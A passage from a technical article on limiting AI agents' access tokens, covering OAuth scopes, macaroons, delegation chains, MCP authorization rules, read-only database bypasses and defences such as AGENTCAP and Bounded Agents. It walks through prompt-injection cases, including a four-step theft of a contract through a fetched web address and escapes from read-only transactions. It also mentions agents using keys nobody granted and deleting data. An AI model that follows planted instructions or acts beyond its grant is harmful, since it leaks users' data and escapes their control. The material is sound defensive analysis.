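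If the developer's repository is on GitHub, the broker can use an installation token, a short-lived token that GitHub issues to an installed app. The broker sends lists of repositories and permissions, and GitHub issues a token with no more access than the app already has. Issues and code are separate permissions, so the agent can read a private repository's issues but not its code, which is close to ideal for the summary.

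GitHub's tokens fit other tasks less well. Write permission for issues covers both labelling and closing them, and write permission for code covers every branch unless the repository has separate branch rules. The token lasts an hour unless the broker revokes it sooner, compared with 60 seconds in Hartman's sample request. If the broker leaves out the list of permissions, GitHub gives the token all the app's permissions, much as ModelsLab does when a login request lists no scopes.

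Rich Authorization Requests, the structured OAuth format, can express limits that none of these three can. A payment request can include the amount, the currency and the recipient's account, and the server has to return the details it granted. But the format restricts nothing until a service defines what its fields mean and checks them on each call. GitHub, for example, doesn't accept such a request for permission to label issues. The format also needs the values in advance, so it could express PAuth's "a quarter of the balance" only if the bank had built a rule for it.

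When a service offers nothing narrow enough, the remaining option is a proxy that holds the broader token and filters the calls.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

In all these systems, someone who wants a narrower token has to go back to the issuer. That is inconvenient if an agent splits its work among twenty helpers that each need slightly different access. Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting the issuer.

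A macaroon is a list of conditions, called caveats, followed by a signature. The signature comes from an HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text to produce a short code. Without the key, nobody can compute the code, and nobody can work back from the code to the key. If the repository's server has a secret key K, it builds a macaroon that permits only reading like this:

s₀ = HMAC(K, token identifier)

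s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "operation = read")

The agent receives the identifier, the caveat and s₁. To give a helper access to bug reports only, the agent adds a caveat and uses the old signature as the key for the new one:

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "label = bug")

It passes on both caveats and s₂ but keeps s₁. The helper can add more caveats in the same way. It can't remove the one about bugs, because it would need s₁, which it can't recover from s₂. When the helper makes a call, the server recomputes the whole chain from K and checks that every caveat holds.

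A server has to know K to check a macaroon, and anyone who knows K can also create unlimited ones. Biscuit, a later design, avoids this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, which contains a public key, and gives the holder the matching private key. The holder uses that key to sign another block of restrictions, which contains the next public key, and so on. Any server with the issuer's public key can check the chain without being able to create tokens. Biscuit's restrictions are written in a small logic language, so they can be more complex than a simple comparison.

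Neither design replaces the broker's decision. Narrowing is voluntary, and an agent that has followed a planted note has no reason to restrict itself. The broker therefore has to add its own caveats before the agent receives the token. The service, or a proxy in front of it, also has to support the format, but most of the services described here accept only their own tokens.

### Passing authority along a chain of agents

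Suppose the developer's agent gives the bug reports to a second agent for analysis, and the second agent gives some of them to a third. If F₀, F₁ and F₂ are the three agents' grants, and A(F) is again a grant's footprint, the chain is safe only if

A(F₂) ⊆ A(F₁) ⊆ A(F₀)

A grant may stay the same size when one agent delegates to another, but it must never grow, because a single expansion undoes all the earlier narrowing. If the second agent could obtain write permission that the first never had, a planted note could get issues closed just by persuading the first agent to delegate the job.

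Token exchange can record such a chain by placing one "act" claim inside another, with the current agent outermost. But the repository's server must base its decision only on the current agent and the token's main claims, and the earlier agents are listed just for information. The record also omits what each agent was allowed to do, so a server that receives the third agent's token can't check whether any of the exchanges widened the grant.

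Several Internet-Drafts try to fill this gap. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out that token exchange has no interoperable rules for preserving and validating the path. Their draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, defines six profiles that supply such rules. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a record for each hop that identifies both agents and the time, and can include the scope and a more detailed policy. Each hop's scope must be equal to or narrower than the previous hop's.

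In Liu and colleagues' draft, the authorization server signs every record, and the agent that delegates should sign it too. The second signature prevents a compromised server from inventing a delegation. It doesn't help if the agent itself is compromised, since a manipulated agent can still sign a bad delegation.

For plain scopes, the server can check that a new grant is narrower than the old one by using a map from scopes to operations. But the draft also allows policies written as small programs, and the server would then have to establish that the new program never permits something the old one would refuse. The draft leaves the method to implementers. Macaroons avoid this comparison because the server applies every condition in the chain, so a new condition can only remove options. A delegation server could do the same by enforcing the old policy alongside the new one.

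*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) applies existing standards to agents instead of proposing new protocols. Its authors include staff of Amazon's cloud division, OpenAI and Okta. Okta's Aaron Parecki co-wrote both this draft and Liu's, so the two camps overlap.

### Call budgets in AGENTCAP

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) goes further and issues a separate token for each approved tool call or small group of calls. The agent's software sends the proposed call to a policy engine, along with a purpose from a fixed list. If the engine approves, it signs a token that specifies one agent, one session, one action, one resource and that purpose, with an expiry time and a budget of permitted calls. A gateway checks all this before forwarding the call to the MCP server. In the sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and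 permits one payment.

An agent can delegate a token to another agent in the same session. The action and resource must stay the same, and the budget and lifetime cannot increase. Each token has a delegation depth, which is how many more times agents may pass it on, and this must fall at each hop. The gateway verifies the whole chain back to the original token. It doesn't have to compare policies, because only numerical limits change along the chain.

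The published rule compares each token only with its parent, so it doesn't limit the combined total when an agent delegates to several others. An agent with a budget of ten calls could give two helpers ten each, and both new tokens would satisfy the rule. The gateway would have to count the helpers' calls against the parent's budget to keep the total at ten.

Suresh and Gao tested the system on two prompt injection benchmarks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked versions, and InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases.

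| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AGENTCAP | Successful attacks with AGENTCAP | User tasks completed under attack, without | User tasks completed under attack, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

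These large reductions came with a small drop in completed tasks. The drop was larger for GPT-5.4 on AgentDojo without attacks, at 7.2 percentage points, or seven of the 97 tasks. With Progent, a rival system in which a model writes the policies during the run, GPT-4o resisted about as many attacks on AgentDojo, but the agent completed only 59.64% of the attacked tasks. The checks are fast, with a median time of 67 microseconds to issue a token and 151 microseconds for a chain of three delegations.

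The comparison with Progent somewhat favours AGENTCAP, because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, and a company can't read its users' requests in advance. Suresh and Gao did freeze the policies before the test and included no rules aimed at particular attacks. However, each condition ran only once, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence. Some attacks that still worked on GPT-4o used a value the policy had failed to protect, and others sought only a misleading reply, which no check on tool calls can prevent.

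Most of the protection probably comes from the checks the engine runs before it issues a token, not from the token's own limits. One check looks at where a value came from, so the engine refuses to issue a token for a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text, such as a planted transaction record. Another prevents an agent from holding two permissions that are dangerous together, which the four-set intersection can't do. In one controlled scenario, the full system blocked all three malicious calls, while a version that checked only lifetimes and budgets let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Even a budget of one call wouldn't have protected PocketOS's database.

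The engine also keeps a trust score for each agent, so a mistaken refusal can block the agent's later requests. An agent starts at 0.8, each refusal multiplies its score by 0.7, and each normal outcome closes 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money. A single refusal would drop a new agent to 0.56, and it would then need 79 normal outcomes before it could send money again.

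### Limits on who can use a token, where and for how long

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* defines a way to make a token sender-constrained, meaning tied to its proper holder. The agent's software generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. When it requests a token, it proves that it has the private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For every call, the software signs a new statement that includes the web address, the type of request and the time, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log can't produce the signature without also reading the private key, so the key belongs in protected hardware or a separate process, not in a file next to the token.

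An audience restriction limits a token to one service. If the developer's agent mistakenly sends its repository token to a hostile server, that server can't use the token at the company's payroll system, but it can still use it at the repository unless DPoP prevents it. A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. A short lifetime would have made the forgotten key at PocketOS harmless, and so would DPoP if its private key had been stored elsewhere. An audience restriction would not have helped at PocketOS, because the agent used the key at the service that had issued it.

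None of these measures checks whether an action suits the task. Suppose the broker had granted the developer's agent write access, and the planted note then led it to close the older issues. The agent's software would sign each call with the right key and send it to the right server, perhaps ten seconds after receiving the token. All three checks would pass, and the issues would close. The measures protect against people who shouldn't have the token, but prompt injection works through the program the token was issued to. Only the narrower scope, or a check on the call itself, would stop the agent.

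### MCP's rules on audience and passing tokens through

The Model Context Protocol makes the audience restriction mandatory for servers that use its authorization rules. The client must specify the MCP server it wants a token for, using a field that *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020) defines. The client must send this field even if the authorization server doesn't support it. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says the MCP server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it. The same document recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

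An MCP server often has to call another service. If the developer's agent uses an MCP server that fetches issues from GitHub, the rules require one token for the agent's connection to the server and another for the server's connection to GitHub. The server must not forward the agent's token to GitHub. Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for this ban on "token passthrough". GitHub's logs could attribute requests to the wrong party, a client could bypass limits that the MCP server is supposed to apply, and someone with a stolen token could use the server as a relay to extract data.

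The broker may give the agent a read-only token for the MCP server, but the ban means that GitHub never receives it. If the server's own GitHub credential permits writing, only the server's check of the agent's scopes stops the agent from closing an issue. A server that omits this check on one of its tools becomes a confused deputy. It is better to narrow the server's credential to match the agent's token, through token exchange if the outside service trusts the same authorization server, or with a read-only installation token in GitHub's case.

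These rules are in the current specification, dated 28 July 2026, and many servers are older. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not follow them. A company that relies on the audience check should therefore test it, for instance by sending the server a valid token meant for a different server and confirming that the token is rejected.

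In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) list DPoP as an unfinished part of MCP and acknowledge that the current rules assume a person approves access in a browser. They plan to use token exchange as part of supporting agents that have their own identity or delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. The next specification is due on 30 March 2027, but under the release rules in *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026), any proposal that isn't ready will move to a later one.

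## What read-only means and what it still allows

The developer's agent now has a token with the scope "issues:read". To enforce that scope, the repository's server or a proxy has to decide which requests count as reading. It can go by the type of web request, the name of the permission, a label on the tool, the text of a database query, or the rights of the account that runs the query. Each of these tests gets some requests wrong. Even with a perfect test, a misled agent could still do harm by leaking what it reads.

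### Web requests and permission names

Every HTTP request has a method, such as GET for fetching data or POST for submitting it. A proxy can enforce read-only access by forwarding only GET requests, which requires almost no knowledge of the service behind it.

That rule blocks some harmless reads, because many services take searches by POST when the search terms are too long for a web address. Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) point out in *The HTTP QUERY Method* that nobody can recognise such a request as a search without specific knowledge of the service. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, takes both queries and changes by POST, so a proxy that forwards only GET requests would block them all. Their standard adds a QUERY method, which carries the search in the body of the request and marks it as safe. A proxy could let QUERY requests through, but only once services support them.

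A GET request that changes something is more dangerous. HTTP defines a request as "safe" when the client doesn't request or expect a change, but that definition doesn't prevent the server from making one.

In Kubernetes, which runs programs in containers across many machines, a permission that looks read-only can let its holder run commands. On each machine, a component called the kubelet translates HTTP methods into permissions, so a GET request needs the "get" permission and a POST request needs "create". But some of the kubelet's addresses let a caller run commands inside a container over a WebSocket, a two-way connection that always opens with a GET request, so the "get" permission is enough. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* now warns that "get" on "nodes/proxy" is not a read-only permission.

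Administrators had routinely given monitoring tools that permission as the minimal read-only choice. In early 2026, security researchers showed that it was enough to run commands in any container on the machines the tool could reach, according to Kubernetes (2026). A broker that judged permissions by their names would also have approved it. Finer permissions have been generally available since version 1.36 in April, so a monitoring tool no longer needs the broad one.

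### Tool labels

An MCP server can label a tool as read-only, and a client may then run that tool without asking the user to confirm. A tool with no label counts as one that might write and destroy data. A March post from Model Context Protocol (2026) says these labels are only hints. A server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so clients must not trust labels from untrusted servers.

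Documentation and code disagree fairly often. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don't believe everything you read*, compared the two for 10,240 MCP servers. Their program traced the functions in each server's code, used a language model to describe the code's actual and documented behavior, and measured how well the two descriptions matched. In 1,393 servers, a little over 13%, the match was 80% or lower. One server they examined, zerops-mcp, was documented as having read-only GitHub integration, but its code included an undocumented function for changing user information.

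The 13% covers undocumented functions of every kind, so it isn't the share of read-only tools that have undocumented write functions. The figure also depends on a model's reading of the code.

Some undeclared writes are harmless, such as Li and colleagues' example of a tool that looks up a user's profile and also records the time of the lookup. Recording the time is technically a write, but nearly all services keep logs, so a rule against it would exclude most of them. In practice, "read-only" has to mean that an operation doesn't change anything its users care about, and someone has to decide what that includes.

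### Inspecting database queries

Reads are harder to separate from writes in database tools. An agent that answers questions about a company's data usually writes its own queries in SQL, the standard database language, and sends them all through a single tool. The same tool can look up an order or delete the table of orders, so neither the HTTP method nor a label on the tool shows whether a query reads or writes data.

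An MCP server can enforce read-only access by inspecting each query before passing it on. AWS's MCP server for PostgreSQL databases refused queries containing anything on a list of forbidden inputs. According to HOL's *CVE-2026-85787*, the list omitted a function that changes database settings, which a query can call while looking like an ordinary lookup. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026) warns that someone could use the gap to modify data in read-only mode by planting text in material that a user's agent processes. Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) described a second gap in the same check, which might let an attacker run operating system commands on a database host that the customer manages. Version 1.1.7 of the server, released in June, fixes both.

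Other products have had similar faults. *CVE-2025-59333 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes another MCP database server that failed to enforce its read-only mode. *MCP Servers for SQL*, by the software vendor Draxlr, reports that Maximilian Hildebrand, an independent security tester, found ways around read-only protection in 14 such servers in July 2026.

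These faults are hard to eliminate because the intermediary has to predict what the database will do with a piece of text. PostgreSQL has a large set of built-in functions, and administrators can add more. If the intermediary wrongly treats one of them as read-only, it can let a write through.

AWS recommends relying mainly on a database account that has only the privileges the MCP server needs, with the query check as a second layer. PostgreSQL then rejects a forbidden write however the query is worded. That order seems right, since the account's privileges apply at the point where the write would happen.

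Some services don't offer narrower access. Every access token for the budgeting service Lunch Money can both read and write, as Prilik, a user, complains in *Scoped Permissions / Read-Only Access Tokens*. Prilik built an MCP server that filters out the write operations before connecting an agent.

### The flaw in the reference Postgres server

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL took a third approach. It didn't inspect queries. Instead, it had PostgreSQL open a read-only transaction, ran the agent's query inside it and then cancelled the transaction. Inside such a transaction, the database itself refuses to change or delete tables. (PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* calls this a "high-level notion of read-only" because it doesn't prevent every write to disk.)

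Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes how an agent could bypass the read-only transaction, even though the service appeared to enforce it. The MCP server passed the agent's text to the database unchanged, and the text could contain several commands. One command could end that transaction, and those after it would run with all the rights of the server's database account. In Datadog's demonstration, a single request deleted every table.

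Since the fix, the server sends each query in a form that permits only one command, so a query can't end the transaction and then run more commands. The server also closes the database connection after each call. Previously, calls could share a connection, so a setting changed during one call could affect the next, even if the next call came from another user. An attacker could, for instance, set the time limit so low that other users' queries failed.

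A restricted account would have prevented the deletion but not the change to the time limit, because an account that cannot alter data can still alter the settings of its own connection. Account rights are therefore also an imperfect test of whether a command only reads. They do protect the data even if the agent's text escapes the transaction, and separate connections protect users from each other.

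The fix was also slow to reach users. A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Anthropic corrected the source code in May 2025 and archived the project the same day, but the package that people download remained unpatched. That package still had about 21,000 downloads a week when Datadog Security Labs published its study that August. A company that relies on an MCP server's read-only mode should therefore check which version it runs.

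### Supabase's read-only mode

Supabase, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, enforces read-only mode mainly through the database account. When a customer turns the mode on, Supabase's MCP server runs the agent's queries as a database user that can only read. According to Supabase, the mode also disables 11 other tools that make changes, such as those for creating projects and deleting branches (separate copies of a database for development).

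In earlier versions, the read-only setting applied only to the database tools, according to an older copy of the instructions in Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants*. The database account enforced read-only access to the database, but an agent could still create a project in the customer's Supabase account, which can cost money.

Supabase recommends read-only mode as the default, but a customer who leaves the setting out of the server's address also gets the tools that can write data. Few people seem to choose such modes on their own. About 17% of users turn on a similar mode in GitHub's tools, according to Model Context Protocol. A broker could add the setting for users.

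### What a correct read-only grant still permits

Even if every check works and the agent can't change anything through its grant, it may still read something that gives it more power. Superuser accounts in PostgreSQL can read the tables where the database keeps credentials, which is one reason AWS advises against connecting an agent through them. Forkast describes a flaw in another product, Postgres MCP Pro, in which a query that passed as a read could call functions that read files on the database server. Mailboxes contain password-reset links, and build logs sometimes contain keys. The agent might then use a key that nobody gave it for the task, as happened at PocketOS.

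A read-only agent can also mislead the person it works for. The planted note in the developer's repository can't make the agent close any issues, but it might lead the model to leave a serious bug out of the summary, or to report that ten issues are duplicates. The developer has permission to close those issues and may do so by hand, which no restriction on the agent's token can prevent.

Disclosure is the third danger, and read-only access sometimes prevents it. Willison (2025) described an attack on people who used the coding agent Cursor with Supabase. An attacker submits a support message containing instructions for the agent. When the agent reads the table of messages, it may follow those instructions and copy secret tokens from a private table into the support conversation, where the attacker can see them. The information leaves through a database write, so Supabase's read-only mode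 would block this attack.

Willison calls the underlying danger the "lethal trifecta", in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Read-only access stops the agent from passing data out by writing it to the database, but the agent may have another way to send it.

### Reading mail and fetching web pages

Suppose a user tells an agent to summarise the morning's email and look up the programme of a conference that one message mentions. The broker grants "gmail.readonly" and permission to fetch web pages. Each grant looks harmless because the agent can't send, delete or label a message, and it can't submit anything to a website except by requesting a page.

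One of the morning's messages comes from an attacker. It looks like a conference invitation, but it also contains an instruction to find a recent contract in the mailbox and add its text to the end of the conference site's address. The attacker runs that site. The attack then takes four steps:

1. The agent reads the invitation, which "gmail.readonly" permits.
2. The model follows the instruction and the agent finds and reads the contract, which the same scope permits.
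3. The agent requests the page, with the contract's text in the address. This is a GET request, so the web tool permits it.
4. The attacker's server records the address in its log and returns an ordinary conference programme.

The user gets a correct summary and a real-looking programme. Reschke and colleagues note that web addresses are more likely to be logged than request bodies, and that the HTTP standard recommends supporting addresses of at least 8,000 bytes. One request could therefore carry about a thousand words of the contract.

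Every check in this example gives the right result for what it tests. The agent only reads from Gmail and only requests a page from the website. Both tools could accurately be labeled read-only, so a client that skips confirmation for such tools would never prompt the user. The combined footprint of the two grants includes reading messages and fetching pages but not disclosing the contract, because the harm comes from carrying data from one operation into the other.

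The broker could prevent this by limiting the web tool to approved sites, or to addresses the user typed. It could also refuse to fetch any page once the agent has read private mail, but it would need a record of what the agent has done.

### Forbidden combinations in Bounded Agents

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds that record into the authorisation system. A scope in this August paper has four parts: the resources the agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform in one session (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

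S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The new scope includes only the permissions that both original scopes contain, but it includes every ban from either one. If the first scope bans combining private mail with outside web requests, and the second bans combining customer records with outside email, the second agent must obey both bans. It can't remove a ban by delegating the work again.

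A gateway outside the model records the types of action the agents have taken in the session. Before each new action, it checks whether that action would complete a forbidden pair. In the mail example, the pair would be "read private mail" and "contact an outside site". When the agent reads the invitation, the gateway records a private read, and it then blocks the later request for the attacker's page. The system can also ban longer sequences in a particular order, such as reading a document, copying it to a shared file and then sending that file.

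Muruaga proves that the agents can't produce a prohibited outcome if the policy bans at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The gateway would refuse whichever of the two actions came second. The proof assumes that the list of bans is complete and that the gateway considers one action at a time, since otherwise two agents could each perform half of a forbidden pair at the same moment.

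The tests used three collections of attacks on agents. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Benchmark | Type of attack | Without the system | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | Direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | Disruptive | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench | Stealthy | 100% | 30% |
| AgentDojo | Sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
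| AgentDojo | Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo | Manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 100% rates are assumptions, not measurements of how often models obey attackers. For the first two benchmarks, Muruaga assumed the model would make the attacker's call and checked only whether the gateway would block it. For AgentDojo, the test inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one. This is a sensible way to test a gateway, since the result doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists attacks. But the inserted attacks didn't adapt to the defence, and Muruaga corrected unworkable policies before the final runs.

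The system stops data theft well because theft usually takes two steps, reading and sending, and the system bans that combination. Much of the remaining harm on InjecAgent takes one permitted step, such as a payment to the wrong person, so banning combinations can't prevent it. The results also depend heavily on having a complete list of banned pairs. When Muruaga removed one pair from the InjecAgent policy, the success rate for data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

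The full system also hinders legitimate work. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13.9 percentage points fewer AgentDojo tasks, or 8.6 points fewer if a simulated person could approve high-impact actions. Progent, with rules written by hand, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison, and its agents completed 1.6 points more tasks. The main argument for banning combinations is therefore that the policies take less effort to write. Muruaga covered the 32 tools in AgentDojo's office tasks with seven forbidden pairs and eight forbidden sequences.

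### How finely to classify actions

The gateway checks types of action rather than individual tools, so someone has to assign each tool to a type. Mistakes in this step caused all the stealthy attacks that the gateway failed to block on Agent Security Bench. These attacks used two data-export tools that were classified in the test as "write" instead of "send outside". An existing ban would have blocked both tools if they had been classified correctly.

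Broad action types cause a different problem. Of the 18 attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo, 14 used the same type of action as the user's own task. In 12 of these, the attacker wanted to create a calendar event, the user's task also involved writing something, and the gateway could not tell the two writes apart. The other four succeeded because the policy did not ban reading and then deleting.

In the mail example, most people would classify fetching a web page as reading. The gateway would then record two reads, find no forbidden pair and allow the contract to be sent out. The ban works only if someone has recognised that a request to an outside site also sends information to it.

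Muruaga's system can also lift the ban on a forbidden pair of actions if the task declared at the start of the session explicitly calls for both. The user in the example asked for both mail and a web page, so the ban might not be in force when the attack arrives. Bans on ordered sequences have no such exception, but a ban on reading mail and then fetching a page would block the user's own request. For a task that needs both actions, limiting the sites the agent can reach is a better defence.

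The gateway also discards all its state when a session ends. In one of Muruaga's own tests, an attack succeeded by reading data in one session and sending it in another. Catching such attacks would require a broker that correlates activity across sessions, and often across several agents.

### A separate route for writes

Many useful tasks require writing. The developer might want the agent to label the issues as well as summarise them. The developer can let the agent propose changes and have a separate program check and apply them, instead of giving the agent a token that allows writing.

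GitHub uses this design in Agentic Workflows, its system for running agents automatically on a repository. As GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains, the agent reads through one MCP server and submits proposed changes to another, which stores them. After the agent exits, ordinary code filters the proposals by type and number, moderates their content and removes secrets. A separate job with write permission then makes the remaining changes. According to GitHub, even an attacker with full control of the agent can't directly modify the repository.

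The person who sets up the workflow chooses which changes the agent may propose. For the triage task, the developer could let the agent propose adding only the labels "bug" and "enhancement". Under the defaults in GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow can add up to three labels in a run, so the developer would have to raise that limit for a long list of issues. If the planted note led the model to propose closing the older issues, they would stay open, because the workflow has no way to close them. If the developer allowed closing, the default limit would be one issue per run, and the developer could restrict closing to issues that already have a particular label.

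This route can allow labelling and closing separately, which GitHub's own tokens can't do. It resembles a proxy that filters calls, but the checks run after the agent has finished. They can therefore cover all its proposals together, and the agent can't respond to a refusal by rewording a proposal.

A proposal can pass the checks and still be wrong, such as when a model labels a serious bug as an "enhancement". For code, GitHub recommends that the agent propose a pull request, which a person can review before merging.

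The route can also leak information. If the agent can read private files and propose comments on a public issue, a planted note could lead it to put the private material in a comment. Software can recognise many keys by their format, and GitHub's checks can remove web addresses, but a paraphrase of a confidential plan looks like any other text. GitHub also uses a firewall to limit the agent to listed internet destinations, which would block the attacker's site in the mail example unless someone had listed it.

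Because writes are delayed until the run has ended, an agent can't create an issue and then use the result in its next step. SSW, a software consultancy, advises splitting such work into separate workflows, each starting after the previous one has made its changes.

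## How agents respond to a reduced grant, and how much harm it prevents

GitHub's workflow checks an agent's proposals after the agent has exited, so a refusal can't change what the agent does. Most brokers respond while the agent is still working, so their response affects whether the agent finishes the task, gives up or looks for another way to get the access it requested.

### Three answers to an excessive request

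Suppose the developer's agent requests permission to read and write issues, but the broker's policy allows it only to read them. The broker can refuse the whole request, grant read access and tell the agent that it left out write access, or grant read access without telling it. The choice matters when the agent later tries to write, either because the developer also asked it to add labels or because the planted note misled the model.

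After an outright refusal, the agent's software gets an error message instead of a token, so it can't fetch any issues. If the error names the permissions that policy allows, the software can make a second request for read access alone and then produce the summary. If it has no code to do this, the developer gets no summary until somebody changes the software's configuration. Either way, the refusal signals before any work begins that the software can't write.

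In a declared downgrade, the broker returns the token with a statement that its scope is "issues:read". OAuth requires this statement whenever the granted scope differs from the requested one. The agent's software can then remove the tools that change issues from the list it gives the model. If the developer asked for labels, the agent can say at the start that it can only suggest them. If the planted note prompts the model to close an issue, the model has no tool for doing so, and the server would refuse the call anyway.

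If the broker downgrades a token without telling the agent, the agent's software still treats the token as read-write. The agent reads the issues, sends its first change and gets a 403 error. A generic error doesn't show whether the server is faulty, the issue is locked or the permission is missing, so the agent may repeat the call, try a different tool or abandon a summary it could have finished.

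The older issues stay open in all three cases, because the agent never has a token that can close them. The cases differ in how much work the agent wastes and what it tries next.

### The case for refusing outright

*Credential Broker & Token Vending* describes how a developer replaced three permanent GitHub tokens on a multi-agent platform with a broker that issues tokens lasting about an hour. Each agent names the repositories and permissions it needs, and the broker compares them with limits in a configuration file. If any part of the request exceeds the limits, the broker deliberately returns an error instead of a token. Raising a limit means changing that file, and a reviewer has to approve the change.

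The developer argues that a smaller token only postpones the failure. An agent that requests write access and silently receives read access will start work, then get a 403 error from GitHub when it tries to write. The agent needs code to handle a failure either way, and an early failure is easier to diagnose.

A reduced grant can also leave a task half done. Suppose an agent merges duplicate issues by copying their comments into one issue and then closing the rest. If a proxy lets it comment but not close issues, the copied comments appear in two places and the duplicates stay open. A read-only grant can't cause this, because the agent never makes the first change. The argument is therefore strongest against grants that allow some writes and withhold others.

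This argument also applies more to reducing a grant without telling the agent than to reducing the grant itself. The same broker's replies list each token's permissions, so an agent with a smaller grant could check the list before starting.

Refusal suits this platform because its agents request exact permissions, so an excessive request is a sign of a configuration error. But when an MCP server doesn't name the scopes an operation needs, a client that requests every scope the server publishes is following the protocol. A broker that refused such requests would block a lot of ordinary work, and its operator might well respond by raising the permission ceiling.

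For the developer's summary, a declared downgrade is the better default. Refusal makes more sense when a partial grant is useless, such as when an agent has to publish a release but may only read the code. The broker can't use OAuth's scope field to tell these cases apart, because the field is a plain list with no way to mark which permissions are essential. The broker would have to get that information from its own policy or from an extra field.

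There is little reason to avoid telling an agent that its grant was reduced, even if the agent may have been misled, because the first 403 error reveals much the same information about the policy.

### Asking for more permission during the task

An agent with a reduced grant may later have a good reason to write. MCP handles this with its step-up procedure, which works as follows:

1. The server answers a call with a 403 error and lists the scopes that the operation needs.
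2. The client combines those scopes with the ones it requested before.
3. The client sends the combined list to the authorization server, which may ask the user to approve it.
4. The client repeats the original call with the new token. After a few failures, it should treat the refusal as permanent.

According to the Model Context Protocol, a client acting for a user should attempt this procedure, while a client acting on its own behalf may abort the request instead.

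If the developer has asked for labels, the procedure works well. The developer sees one prompt, approves it and gets the labels. But the planted note can trigger the same procedure. The model tries to close an issue, the server returns an error that specifies the write scope, and the client requests that scope. Because of the downgrade, the developer gets a prompt before a change that would otherwise have been hidden, but the issues are safe only if the developer refuses.

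A broker that decides without a person should apply the same comparison to the later request as to the original one, because an agent's attempt to write is not evidence that the task requires writing.

Because of the combined list in step 2, an agent that received a reduced grant will request the withheld scopes again when it needs a new one. Suppose the agent's software requested "issues:read" and "issues:write" and received only "issues:read". When it later needs to read the build logs, its new request will contain the scope for the logs, "issues:read" and the withheld "issues:write". If the broker passes this request on to the developer, a prompt about build logs will also offer write access to issues.

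One passage in the MCP rules refers to scopes the client was previously *granted*, which would avoid the problem. But the procedure itself uses the scopes the client previously *requested*, as does the Agentic AI Foundation's summary of the rule. A broker can protect the developer by removing any scope it has already refused for this task before showing the prompt.

Some clients have made step-up harder than it should be. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user of the coding agent Cursor reported that the program showed the insufficient-scope error but offered no way to approve the missing scope, so the user had to log out and go through consent again. People who have to do that more than once have a good reason to approve everything at the first login.

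If a user approves everything early, later calls trigger no step-up prompt, because step-up begins only when a scope is missing. WorkOS, a company that sells login software, describes an agent that uses an administrator scope, granted three hours earlier, to call a tool that deletes a production database. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, so the request proceeds. MCP has no standard way for the server to require confirmation that a person is still there. A narrower first grant would at least have produced a prompt before the deletion.

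### How repeated requests wear down an approver

Prompts protect the developer only while the developer reads them. Suppose that a person wrongly approves 5% of unjustified requests, and that each decision is independent. The chance of at least one wrong approval in n requests is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For 20 requests, that comes to 64%. The real figure would probably be worse, since people are unlikely to read the twentieth prompt as carefully as the first.

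Approvers also get used to saying yes when requests for more permission are justified. A broker that relies on a semantic matcher will often withhold a tool that the task needs, as El Helou and colleagues found for tasks with several tools, and each mistake can lead to such a request.

Servers can also increase the number of prompts. If an operation needs three scopes and the server names them one at a time, the user may have to approve the same operation three times. According to the Model Context Protocol, servers should name all the scopes together, and badly configured scopes may require frequent user interaction.

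Under MCP, clients should also limit retries and track repeated requests for the same resource and operation. This does little against a misled agent that changes the request slightly, for example by trying to close issue 12 and then issue 13. The client also runs on the agent's side. The broker should therefore keep its own count for the whole task, in addition to the forced pauses that Hartman recommends. If the developer refuses write access, the refusal should hold until the developer changes the instruction.

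### Replaying the same request with broad and narrow tokens

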